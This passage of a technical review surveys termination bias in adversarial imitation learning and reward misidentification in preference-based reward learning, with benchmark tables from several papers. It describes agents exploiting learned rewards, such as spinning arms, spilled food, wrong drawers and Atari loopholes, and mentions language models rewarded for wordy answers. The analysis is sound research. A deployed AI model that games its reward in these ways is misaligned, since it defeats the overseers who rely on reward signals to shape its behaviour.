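In the three-state task, suppose D is ½ in the absorbing state and the other values stay as they were. After reaching the goal, the learner receives a reward of 0.693 per step indefinitely. The direct path now has a higher return than the looping path, as it should (69.7 versus 69.0), because the detour delays those rewards by two steps.

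Kostrikov and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot arm, which had to touch one of three blocks as quickly as possible or push one block up against another. People gave the demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset. The arm failed completely with −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, even with 600 demonstrations, but learned quickly with the absorbing state.

### Rewards of either sign

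Jena and colleagues prefer a simpler repair, which is to use the difference form and leave the environment alone. In their idealised setting, the discriminator now gives R for a move the expert would make and −R for any other. The looping learner gets −R, then R, then −R again, and the sum from the last step onwards is

−γᵖ⁻¹R / (1 + γ)

This is negative, while finishing earns γᵖ⁻¹R, so finishing gives the higher return for every discount factor. Ending the episode early with a wrong move also gives a lower return than finishing, because that move earns −R where the expert's last move would have earned R.

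The weak point is the assumption that the learner already collects R for most of its steps. Kostrikov and colleagues had already objected that it doesn't do so early in training. An untrained policy behaves so differently from the expert that the discriminator can easily tell them apart, and nearly every reward is negative. If D is 0.1 for everything a clumsy robot does, the reward at each step is −2.2. Staying up for 100 steps then gives a total of −220, while falling over after 10 gives only −22, so the robot learns to fall before it learns any behavior that gets a positive reward.

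### Five grid tasks

Jena and colleagues compared all these options on five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal square, and in DoorKey, it first has to pick up a key and unlock a door. In both, reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode before time runs out. Episodes in the other three can also end early in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode.

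The expert was a trained program that supplied 1,000 rollouts of about ten steps each. The table gives success rates from 20 rollouts for each of three training runs. In the "constant" rows, the researchers fixed D at 0.5, so the learner got the same reward for every step and no information from the demonstrations.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
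| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward in absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The always-positive reward fails almost everywhere, and its episodes run until the time limit, as the derivation predicts. The results for the constant reward of −0.69 are more worrying for anyone who reads success rates. On Empty, a learner given this reward and no demonstrations succeeds every time, so log D's perfect score there is no evidence of imitation. On DistShift, the same learner reaches about three quarters of log D's success rate. RedBlueDoors is a much better test because the learner with the constant reward never succeeds there.

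GoToDoor shows termination bias most clearly. With a constant negative reward, the agent goes to the nearest door, which should be red a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues report a success rate of 0.25 in their text but 0.38 in their table. At either rate, the agent fails the task most of the time, even though it is good at opening doors.

The absorbing state did even worse on GoToDoor, at 0.26. Jena and colleagues argue that this state looks the same whichever door the agent opened, so if most of the return comes from being finished, the choice of door hardly affects the return. This is a real limitation, but they tested their own version of the method, which learned only from fresh rollouts, while the original also reused old ones. They also object that adding a state means modifying the environment, which may not be possible outside a simulator.

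The difference form has the best results, but on GoToDoor it beats log D by only two or three rollouts out of 60. These tasks also favor it, because if the early negative rewards push the agent to end the episode, the agent will at least reach doors and goals, and it can then learn which ones the expert chose.

Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, trained a discriminator only on the learner's behaviour, never on the expert's. It learns to output a low D for everything, so log D becomes a penalty for every step. On several grid mazes and simple 3D mazes, with images as input, agents trained this way did much better than those trained by an adversarial method that had the demonstrations. They failed in a grid with lava, because reaching either the goal or the lava could end the episode quickly. Dsouza also tried several truly constant rewards and, unlike Jena and colleagues,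 could not get them to work, possibly because learning from images is harder.

### Walking tasks reward the opposite bias

In the grid tasks, good behaviour is short. In most of the Gym walking tasks it is long, because a fall ends the episode, and the ranking of the formulas turns upside down. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, trained GAIL on six control tasks with five demonstrations each. These are some of the normalised scores:

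| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| log D | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine, and that the difference form, which its supporters call unbiased, suits only some tasks. The second conclusion seems right and supports Kostrikov and colleagues' objection, but the first doesn't follow from the results. The three formulas do equally well in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode has the same length. They perform differently only in the four tasks where a fall ends the episode. Survival bias is probably present in all four, but it can't lower the score because a pull towards long episodes helps in these tasks.

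The bias alone doesn't explain the high scores. On Hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues got only about a third of the expert's return with an untrained discriminator. A score of 1.01 requires forward movement, which presumably came from the demonstrations. The bias seems to keep the robot upright long enough for it to learn the rest from the discriminator. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also matters, since the difference form did very well on BipedalWalker when Wang and Li switched from PPO to TD3.

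This fits the earlier finding by Orsini and colleagues that the always-positive reward −log(1 − D) lost its lead once they corrected for episode length by adding an absorbing state. With the absorbing state, the difference form did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained program, and log D was only slightly behind.

On the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, −log(1 − D) performed best. Survival bias can't be the reason, because the learner's episodes there always lasted 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect the cause is how each formula treats mismatches. When all episodes have the same length, each formula corresponds to minimising a different measure of distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. The distance for the difference form is infinite if the learner does something the expert never does, while the distance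 for −log(1 − D) has an upper limit. The human demonstrators worked at their own pace and stopped when they liked, so a learner with 200 steps to fill may be unable to match them exactly, and a limited penalty does less harm. With only two such tasks, this explanation is still a guess, but it is a reason not to choose a formula by its bias alone.

### A test for the direction of the bias

A single benchmark can't distinguish a good imitator from one whose bias happens to suit the task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, therefore includes two environments that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or move to a third state and end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the expert keeps going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert ends the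 episode as soon as it can. The demonstrations show the right behavior in both environments, so an unbiased imitator should pass both tests.

Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. So two laboratories could report opposite results for "GAIL" on the same benchmark because of a line of code that neither paper mentions.

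Learning from human preferences has a related problem. The implementation that Freire and colleagues tested compares pairs of clips of equal length. In these two environments every step has the same reward, so clips of equal length always tie and the reward network learns nothing from comparing them. The agent therefore trained on whatever reward the network started with, and its final performance ranged from random to expert across training runs.

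### Episodes of fixed length

If every episode lasts equally long, the learner can't gain anything by prolonging an episode or ending it early. In *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021) recommend DeepMind's Control Suite over Gym partly because its episodes always last 1,000 steps. They argue that on Gym tasks with early termination, any method with strictly positive rewards can do well while ignoring the expert. They also object that Gym robots always start in nearly the same pose, so the learner meets few situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and even behavioural cloning can look good.

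The change of benchmark makes a large difference in their own results. With 1,000 demonstrations of the Control Suite's walking task for Walker, cloning earned a return of 720, against the expert's 983. On Hopper's hopping task, it earned 98 against the expert's 712. A version of GAIL that sees only states and has an always-positive reward earned 977 and 689 on these tasks. Survival bias could not have helped it on either task, so this is some of the best evidence that adversarial imitation does learn from the expert. On the three Humanoid tasks, the same method earned almost nothing until Jaegle and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the discriminator from changing too sharply.

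The open-source library imitation, which Gleave and colleagues presented, stops with an error by default if someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL or preference learning on episodes of varying length. It does this because a termination rule carries information about the task. In CartPole, where the episode ends when a pole falls over, and MountainCar, where it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, the learner only needs to know whether each step is good or bad. According to the library's documentation, the absorbing state doesn't solve this because it only lets every algorithm exploit the leaked information equally well.

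The library still allows exceptions, such as studying the bias itself or working on a complicated task with a trivial termination rule. For example, if the task is to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when the robot falls over, learning that falling is bad won't help it much with the cube. In such cases, researchers should disclose the termination rule prominently.

Fixed-length episodes also have drawbacks. They rule out early termination, which speeds up training because the learner doesn't spend hundreds of steps lying on the floor. Dsouza asks what an agent should do if it reaches the goal and the episode continues. The demonstrations may not show it. Some systems also have endings that can't be removed. For example, a car that has crashed can't keep driving.

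### The bias in recent work

Traffic simulation has this problem. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann et al., 2025) trains simulated drivers on drone recordings of real traffic, using the difference form. A simulated car's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. The discriminator usually recognises simulated driving, so the average reward is negative, which often pushes the cars to end their episodes as fast as possible. A better discriminator gives lower rewards, which further weakens the incentive to avoid a crash.

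An earlier version of their method added a constant 5 to every reward. The new one adjusts the constant during training:

offset = target average reward − current average reward

If simulated steps average a reward of −4 and the target is 9, every step gets an extra 13. In an existing driving model, replacing the constant 5 with the adjustable offset lowered the collision rate from 1.09% to 0.67% on one set of recordings and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. The error in the cars' final positions hardly changed on the first set (7.86 to 7.79 metres) and grew on the second (8.51 to 9.05 metres).

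Konstantinidis and colleagues say that adding a constant does not change which behaviour is optimal with respect to the discriminator. That would be true if all episodes had the same length, but here the constant acts as a survival bonus, which they set by hand. In their tests, raising the target made the cars safer, but beyond a certain point the cars drove less like the people in the recordings. It is sensible to want safe driving in a traffic simulator, but the low collision rate is partly due to a number the researchers chose, not just to the learned reward.

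*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) criticises GAIL's usual reward function for giving too much reward to near-random behaviour, and proposes an S-shaped replacement that stays between 0 and 1. This may well make training more stable. But a reward that is never negative can't penalise an extra step, so the replacement doesn't remove survival bias in tasks where the learner should finish quickly.

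The bias can also appear without a discriminator. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a robot improves an existing policy by learning from the moments when a human supervisor presses an emergency stop, which ends the episode. As a check, the researchers set the reward for interventions to zero, so the robot should have learned nothing from them. It still learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode was itself a heavy penalty because it cut off all the other rewards the robot would have collected.

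Their solution is to treat an emergency stop as a "truncation" instead of a true termination. Reinforcement learning algorithms of this kind estimate the value of a step as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is set to zero at a true termination. At a truncation, the recording ends, but the algorithm still counts the next state's estimated value, as if the robot had carried on. This works because the stop is imposed from outside and gives little evidence of what the robot could have earned afterwards. If the robot has really fallen over, there may be no sensible value to use for the next state.

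The difference form is still used to train robots. *TAD* (October 2026), a paper on training robot policies that act on images and instructions, uses it to reward behaviour that resembles a teacher's recordings. The paper also warns that the discriminator's accuracy and the robot's success at the task can diverge. This can happen even when every episode has the same length.

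## How a learned reward can rise while the task fails

Even when the reward formula and the way episodes end are sound, a learned reward can fit its training data very well and still be badly wrong about behaviour outside that data. Training a policy to maximise the reward tends to produce that behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from rewards learned from comparisons, because it is easy to measure how well they predict new judgements.

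### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. One can write the formula so that only the gap appears:

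P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) and R(B) are the learned returns of the two clips. For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the choice the person made. Training adjusts the reward network to minimize the total loss.

Suppose a person prefers A, but the network currently has R(A) = 1 and R(B) = 2. Then P is 0.27, the loss is 1.31, and training raises R(A) and lowers R(B). If R(A) is already 4 higher than R(B), then P is 0.98, the loss is 0.02, and this comparison hardly changes the network. So once a reward ranks nearly all the pairs correctly by a wide margin, more training on them does little to improve it. The labels also don't record how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between 10 and 11 points produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100.

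### A spoon in one dimension

Consider a robot that feeds a person. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative when the spoon is behind it. A sensible reward is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. Another candidate is −x.

| Position of the spoon | −x | −\|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | +20 | −20 |

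If the spoon stays in front of the mouth in every recorded rollout, the two rewards are equal at every step, so more comparisons between such rollouts can't separate them. But a policy that optimises −|x| stops the spoon at the mouth, while one that optimises −x pushes it as far behind the head as the arm can reach. One comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would be enough to favour −|x|.

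*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned reward that rose while a simulated feeding task failed. Most of the recorded rollouts approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth, where it should have started to fall.

### Accurate rewards, bad policies

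Tien and colleagues studied this kind of failure, called reward misidentification, in three tasks named Reacher, Feeding, and Itch Scratching. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm should touch a target. In Itch Scratching, a robot should scratch a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, they trained an expert on the benchmark reward and then varied how often it acted at random, from 0% to 100% of the time. This gave them 324 rollouts of very mixed quality. They used the benchmark reward to pick the better rollout in each of the 52,326 possible pairs and fitted a reward network to these comparisons. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the benchmark reward, each for a million steps. The test accuracy in the table is the share of pairs from 60 other rollouts that the learned reward ranked correctly.

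| Task (test accuracy) | Policy trained on | Learned return | Benchmark return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (96.6%) | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | Benchmark reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding (97.6%) | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | Benchmark reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching (92.8%) | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | Benchmark reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

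The learned returns rule out a failure of reinforcement learning to find good behaviour as the main cause of the bad policy. If training had been too weak, the good feeding policy would have had a higher learned return than the bad one. Instead, the good policy has a learned return of 124 and the bad one has 277, so even a perfect optimiser would not have chosen the good policy.

Tien and colleagues found a case of weak optimisation in HalfCheetah. With 52,326 comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward had a return of 191 under that reward, while the policy trained on the benchmark reward had 816. The learned reward therefore ranked the two correctly, and the problem was in the policy's training. With only 780 comparisons, HalfCheetah showed the usual failure, with the learned reward scoring its own policy higher, at 1,608 against 1,101. HalfCheetah's benchmark reward depends almost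 entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward network's inputs, so there is less to misidentify.

More data of the same kind had mixed effects on the other tasks. In Feeding, the success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Reacher, the success rate rose only from 4% to 10%, and the benchmark return fell from −13 to −43.

### Irrelevant inputs and unfamiliar states

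The Reacher policy trained on the learned reward folds its arm and spins very fast, even though the same reward correctly ranks a folded arm below one that reaches the target. Spinning raises the reward because the network gave speed a small positive weight. It learned this weight because the arm happened to move slightly faster in high-reward states in the training data. In a hypothetical example, a weight of 0.02 per unit of speed adds at most 0.1 to the reward if the recorded speeds never go above 5, but an arm that spins at a speed of 100 gets 2 extra at every step.

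Speed is a "distractor" here, an input that the benchmark reward doesn't use. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from Reacher, performance improved drastically, and it was worse the more distractors they left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input is the offset between spoon and mouth. The benchmark reward also uses that offset, so it can't be removed.

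The feeding policy also usually failed when the reward network had no information about the food. It moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the benchmark reward without food information still succeeded 99% of the time, so the learned reward needed that information more than the policy did. When food information was included, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time in this experiment, far above the 60% in the main table, so the feeding failure evidently depends on details of the set-up.

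In Itch Scratching, more data, a larger network and fewer distractors each failed to produce a policy that could scratch. A scratch requires contact at a new spot with limited force, and the network's inputs already contained enough information to determine whether one had occurred. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched.

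Test accuracy predicted policy quality poorly. One reward with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%, and some rewards fitted to slightly noisy labels had the same test accuracy as those fitted to perfect labels but produced far worse policies. A test set drawn from the same rollouts as the training set contains no fast-spinning arms, so it can't be used to check what reward a fast-spinning arm would get.

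Tien and colleagues estimated how far each policy had strayed from the comparison data by training a classifier to tell the policy's states from those in the data. Hiding the food raised this measure from 4.7 to 45.7. Adding distractors raised it from 8.6 to 18.7 in Itch Scratching but lowered it from 7.0 to 4.7 in Feeding, so distance from the data is only a rough warning.

### How little error it takes

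In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) explain this problem mathematically and call it an error-regret mismatch. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible return, scaled so that 0 is the best policy and 1 is the worst.

Suppose a learned reward matches the true reward everywhere except on the steps a bad policy takes, where it gives the maximum reward. If those steps make up less than a fraction ε of the training data, the learned reward's average error on the data is less than ε times the reward's range, yet the bad policy is optimal under it. For example, if 0.1% of the recorded steps show spinning arms, a learned reward can have an average error of at most 0.1% of the reward's range and still make spinning optimal.

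If the data cover every possible step at least a little, a small enough error does guarantee a good policy. But the error may have to be tiny. Their bound implies that the guarantee needs an average error below

p × L / √2

at most, where p is the probability of the rarest step in the data and L is the regret one is willing to accept. With a million possible steps, all equally common, and L = 0.1, the error has to be below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range.

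In the post *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, Lukas Fluri stresses that this is a worst-case analysis. It shows that harmful rewards with low error exist, but not how often training finds one. The results of Tien and colleagues suggest that training finds them fairly often. Language models have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, mentions repetitive and wordy answers that get high learned rewards but that people judge to be poor.

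### Fitting the demonstrations or fitting the task

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations. Zhou and Li (*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) call this data alignment and argue that researchers should aim for task alignment instead. In their framework, a task divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy has a higher return under it than every unacceptable policy. The expert doesn't need the highest return under such a reward, only a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

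Since nobody knows which reward is task-aligned, Zhou and Li keep a whole set of candidates, and look for a policy that does well under all of them. A reward belongs to the set if the best policy under it beats the expert by no more than a chosen margin. Their algorithm, PAGAR, then repeats three steps:

1. Train one policy, the antagonist, to get the highest possible return under the current reward.
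2. Train the policy that they actually want, the protagonist, on the same reward.
3. Change the reward to widen the gap between the two returns, without leaving the candidate set.

The gap is the protagonist's regret (here without the 0-to-1 scaling), so the protagonist learns to keep its worst regret small. In an invented version of the earlier mug example, two learned rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. One is high when the mug is close to the rack, and the other is high when the gripper is open and has drawn back.

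| Policy | Return for closeness | Return for gripper | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the mug above the rack | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Drops the mug and draws back | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Puts the mug in the rack | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Under either reward alone, a failing policy ties with the expert. Only the policy that finishes the task does well under both.

In the spoon example, the margin determines whether −x stays in the set. If the arm can reach 20 cm behind the mouth, the best policy under −x beats the expert by 20, so a margin of 5 excludes −x. Inverse reinforcement learning has this advantage over a fixed set of comparisons because it optimises a candidate reward before accepting it. But with a margin of 20, both −x and −|x| are in the set, and the policy with the lowest worst-case regret stops 10 cm behind the mouth, where its regret is 10 under each. Zhou and Li treat the margin as a setting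 to adjust according to results. Their guarantees also assume that the set contains a task-aligned reward. If every candidate has the same flaw, training on all of them does not protect against it.

The paper's best evidence for PAGAR comes from grid mazes where the benchmark reward is zero unless the agent reaches the target, so a high return means the agent finished. With ten demonstrations, PAGAR learned good policies faster than GAIL and a variant called VAIL, and it also beat VAIL with one demonstration. It outperformed the other methods when the demonstrations came from one maze and the agent had to learn in quite different ones.

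The MuJoCo results are weaker evidence about task alignment, for the reasons already given about the benchmark rewards. PAGAR mostly reached the same returns on these tasks in fewer iterations. When Zhou and Li added it to RECOIL, a method that learns from recorded data, the score rose from 81 to 93 on HalfCheetah and from 113 to 121 on Ant, but stayed at 108 on Walker2d.

### Frozen rewards in Atari

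Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games. The agent first learned to copy an expert player. It then trained on rewards from a network, which the researchers kept updating with comparisons of the agent's latest clips, up to 6,800 per run. In most runs, a program labeled each comparison by checking which clip had earned more points. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so the network couldn't use it.

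To test the learned rewards, they took the reward network from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This was not significantly better in any game, even though the reward was fully trained from the start, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned return kept rising while the game score fell sharply, because the agents found loopholes in the reward.

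This happens partly because of timing. The learned reward generally tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, so in some games an agent could collect reward at moments when it hadn't scored. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, reports similar failures when learned rewards were reused to train new policies in simple tabular problems and in continuous control. A reward network that trains alongside one policy receives corrections for that policy's mistakes, but a new policy may make different ones.

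Another problem was that the human annotators' preferences didn't always match the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Labelling mistakes were a smaller problem. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that 5% to 10% of labels were wrong, which did significant damage only in Montezuma's Revenge.

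### Withholding reward in unfamiliar states

If a policy exploits a learned reward in states where the reward has no training data, one response is to set the reward to zero there. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) does this with a second network, D, which estimates whether the learned reward is reliable in a given state. The policy receives the learned reward if D is above 0.5 and zero otherwise. This assumes that rewards are never negative, because replacing a penalty with zero would attract the policy to unfamiliar states.

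Training D is awkward because there are no labelled examples of unreliable states. The states in the reward's training data count as reliable, but the states that the policy visits are a mixture. If D simply learned to separate the two groups, it would end up rejecting good behaviour whenever it came from the policy. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids this by treating the policy's states as unlabelled. It assumes that a share η of them is reliable and works out the rest by subtraction:

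share of unreliable states that D accepts = (share of policy states accepted − η × share of training states accepted) / (1 − η)

If D accepts 50% of the policy's states and 90% of the training states, and η is 0.5, it must accept (0.5 − 0.45) / 0.5 = 10% of the policy's unreliable states. Training lowers this estimate while keeping acceptance of the training states high. With a flexible network, the estimate can fall below zero, which is impossible for a real share and a sign of overfitting. The preferred version therefore sets a floor on it.

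Xu and Denil tested this on a walker and a simulated robot arm, with rewards computed from images. With an ordinary learned reward, the walker struck a walking pose and stood still. An arm meant to lift a toy banana dropped it while its gripper was out of the camera's view and still got a high reward. Another arm, meant to stack two cubes, hid all the objects from the camera. Taking the lowest prediction of several reward networks helped the walker at first, but its performance soon fell because none of the networks was reliable in the new states. With the gate, the lifting arm did about as well as one trained on the benchmark reward.

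The same idea applies to GAIL. As a learner improves, some of its rollouts succeed, but the discriminator is still trained to label them all as non-expert, so it learns to rely on irrelevant details such as lighting. Treating the learner's rollouts as unlabelled gave near-expert performance on lifting. On stacking, it did much better than GAIL but was not optimal.

The weak point is η, which should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil keep it fixed and find a good value by search. D rejects everything if η is too low and accepts everything if it is too high. Anyone who chooses η by benchmark return is using the hidden reward again, which is the problem Hussenot and colleagues found in the tuning of imitation algorithms.

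### When success and a specific failure rise together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the success rate doesn't reveal the problem, unlike the cases so far, where the success rate or game score would have. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open a cabinet's middle drawer, using Robometer, a reward model for robot videos trained on comparisons of rollouts. The success rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the share of rollouts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer further instead also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, with an error margin of 3.6.

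Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all rollouts was only 0.32, because most failures hardly moved any drawer. For training that penalises departures from the starting policy, there is a formula for the best trade-off:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of exp(score / β)

A smaller β makes training follow the reward more strongly. The published averages imply that the remaining failures score about 0.18 on average. If every rollout has the average score for its kind and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. These figures are close to the actual results. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the rollouts it can replace, even if successes score higher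 still.

This also explains why Robometer looked accurate. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to recognise. It ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong on a task where the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The drawer policies showed the same pattern on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8% of 120 trials before training, 24% after training on Robometer and 10% after training on completion.

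### Wider data

The obvious remedy is to collect data in which the misleading cue and success at the task do not always occur together. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this with six small grid tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stands still. If the recorded agents walk to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success. A learned reward that relies on calm water will then be high wherever the agent stands still.

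The algorithm selects for judgement the rollouts that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward, and sorts them into a single ranking. On the task with a row of lava, the average return rose from 8.7 with ordinary preference learning to 17.7, mainly because fewer training runs settled on the wrong goal. The gains on fetching a key and going to a door were tiny. The evidence is not very strong, with five runs per task. The method may also be sensitive to wrong labels, because each judgement affects a rollout's place in the ranking.

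Another option is to ask annotators for their reasons. If they always choose a large red box over a small blue one, we can't tell from the labels whether size or colour matters. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) have annotators add a short reason, such as the robot picking up the large box. Their method splits the network's representation of a rollout into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to account for the choice. It was up to 1.5 times as accurate as other methods in tests with changes such as swapped colours, and gave up to twice the policy performance on new tasks. But a reason has to be precise to help. A network couldn't learn from "the spoon is closer to the mouth" what to do once the spoon is past the mouth.

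*Dream2Reward* (2026) uses only successful demonstrations. Its model predicts how the scene would change next in a successful run, and the reward depends on whether the actual change has a similar direction and size. The paper reports that policies exploited this reward less than rewards based on estimated progress, including on real robots.

### Fresh comparisons during training

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the learned reward only when they froze it. While they kept collecting comparisons, the learned return sometimes rose as the score dropped, but annotators could mark the new behaviour as bad as soon as it became common. This agrees with the endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected all the comparisons at the start.

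Tien and colleagues had less success. They added comparisons of ten new rollouts from the latest policy, retrained the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. Test error remained very low, but the policies still performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration, and it differs from the Atari work in its tasks, labels and retraining schedule, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the worse results.

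New comparisons can correct the reward only for behaviour that appears in them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows this in a small grid world where a robot should visit tomatoes, but its initial reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler. The robot goes to the sprinkler and stays there, so new rollouts contain little information about tomatoes, and an ordinary method still performs poorly after a substantial number of comparisons. The paper's own repair method needs relatively few. A policy that exploits a bad reward explores poorly, so a supervisor who sees only the latest policy's rollouts may never get to compare the sprinkler with the tomatoes.

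### Staying close to the data

A policy can't exploit unfamiliar states that it never visits. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists starting from a cloned policy as one existing way to limit early exploration, but notes that rewards are still unreliable when the important details fill only a small part of the image.

Tien and colleagues added a penalty to the learned reward for states unlike the training data, as estimated by a classifier. They tried four penalty weights, and the policies got worse. The classifier stayed fixed during training, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as the reward's. A penalty computed exactly from the action probabilities of the new and starting policies wouldn't have this particular loophole.

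Even an exact penalty doesn't fix the reward. Fluri and colleagues prove that harmful rewards with low error can still exist under such penalties if the data rarely cover the worst behaviour. In the drawer experiments, the starting policy already produced the wrong-drawer failures, so staying close to it couldn't exclude them. These failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, and gentler training only slowed the increase.

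Luo and colleagues got better results by changing the reward. After each simulated rollout, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place, re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer. A robot that had opened the upper drawer no longer got credit for it. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure of completion. This method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator and an instruction that names the right object. It also only removes credit for moving the wrong objects.

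## Testing the learned reward itself

A high benchmark return supports a learned reward only if a worse reward would have led to a lower return. The simplest way to check this is to train on a worse reward. A constant-reward control replaces the learned reward with a single fixed number, and a wrong-reward control uses random numbers or the benchmark reward with its sign reversed. The rest of the training run stays the same.

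### Hopper without demonstrations

As a constant-reward control, Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper with an untrained discriminator. Every step earned a reward of 0.69, so the learner could raise its total reward only by staying up longer. It still reached a benchmark return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's.

Standing still until time runs out earns about the same return as this learner did, so it may have learned little besides how to balance. It still outperformed behavioural cloning, which did have demonstrations. That comparison is a bit unfair to cloning, because the researchers kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration.

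Given this control, a normalised score of 0.35 on Hopper is hardly evidence of imitation, while about two thirds of a score of 1.0 must come from something other than the constant reward. The control should include both positive and negative constants, because in one of Jena and colleagues' grid tasks the agent always succeeded with the negative constant and never with the positive one.

### Offline benchmarks that barely need a reward

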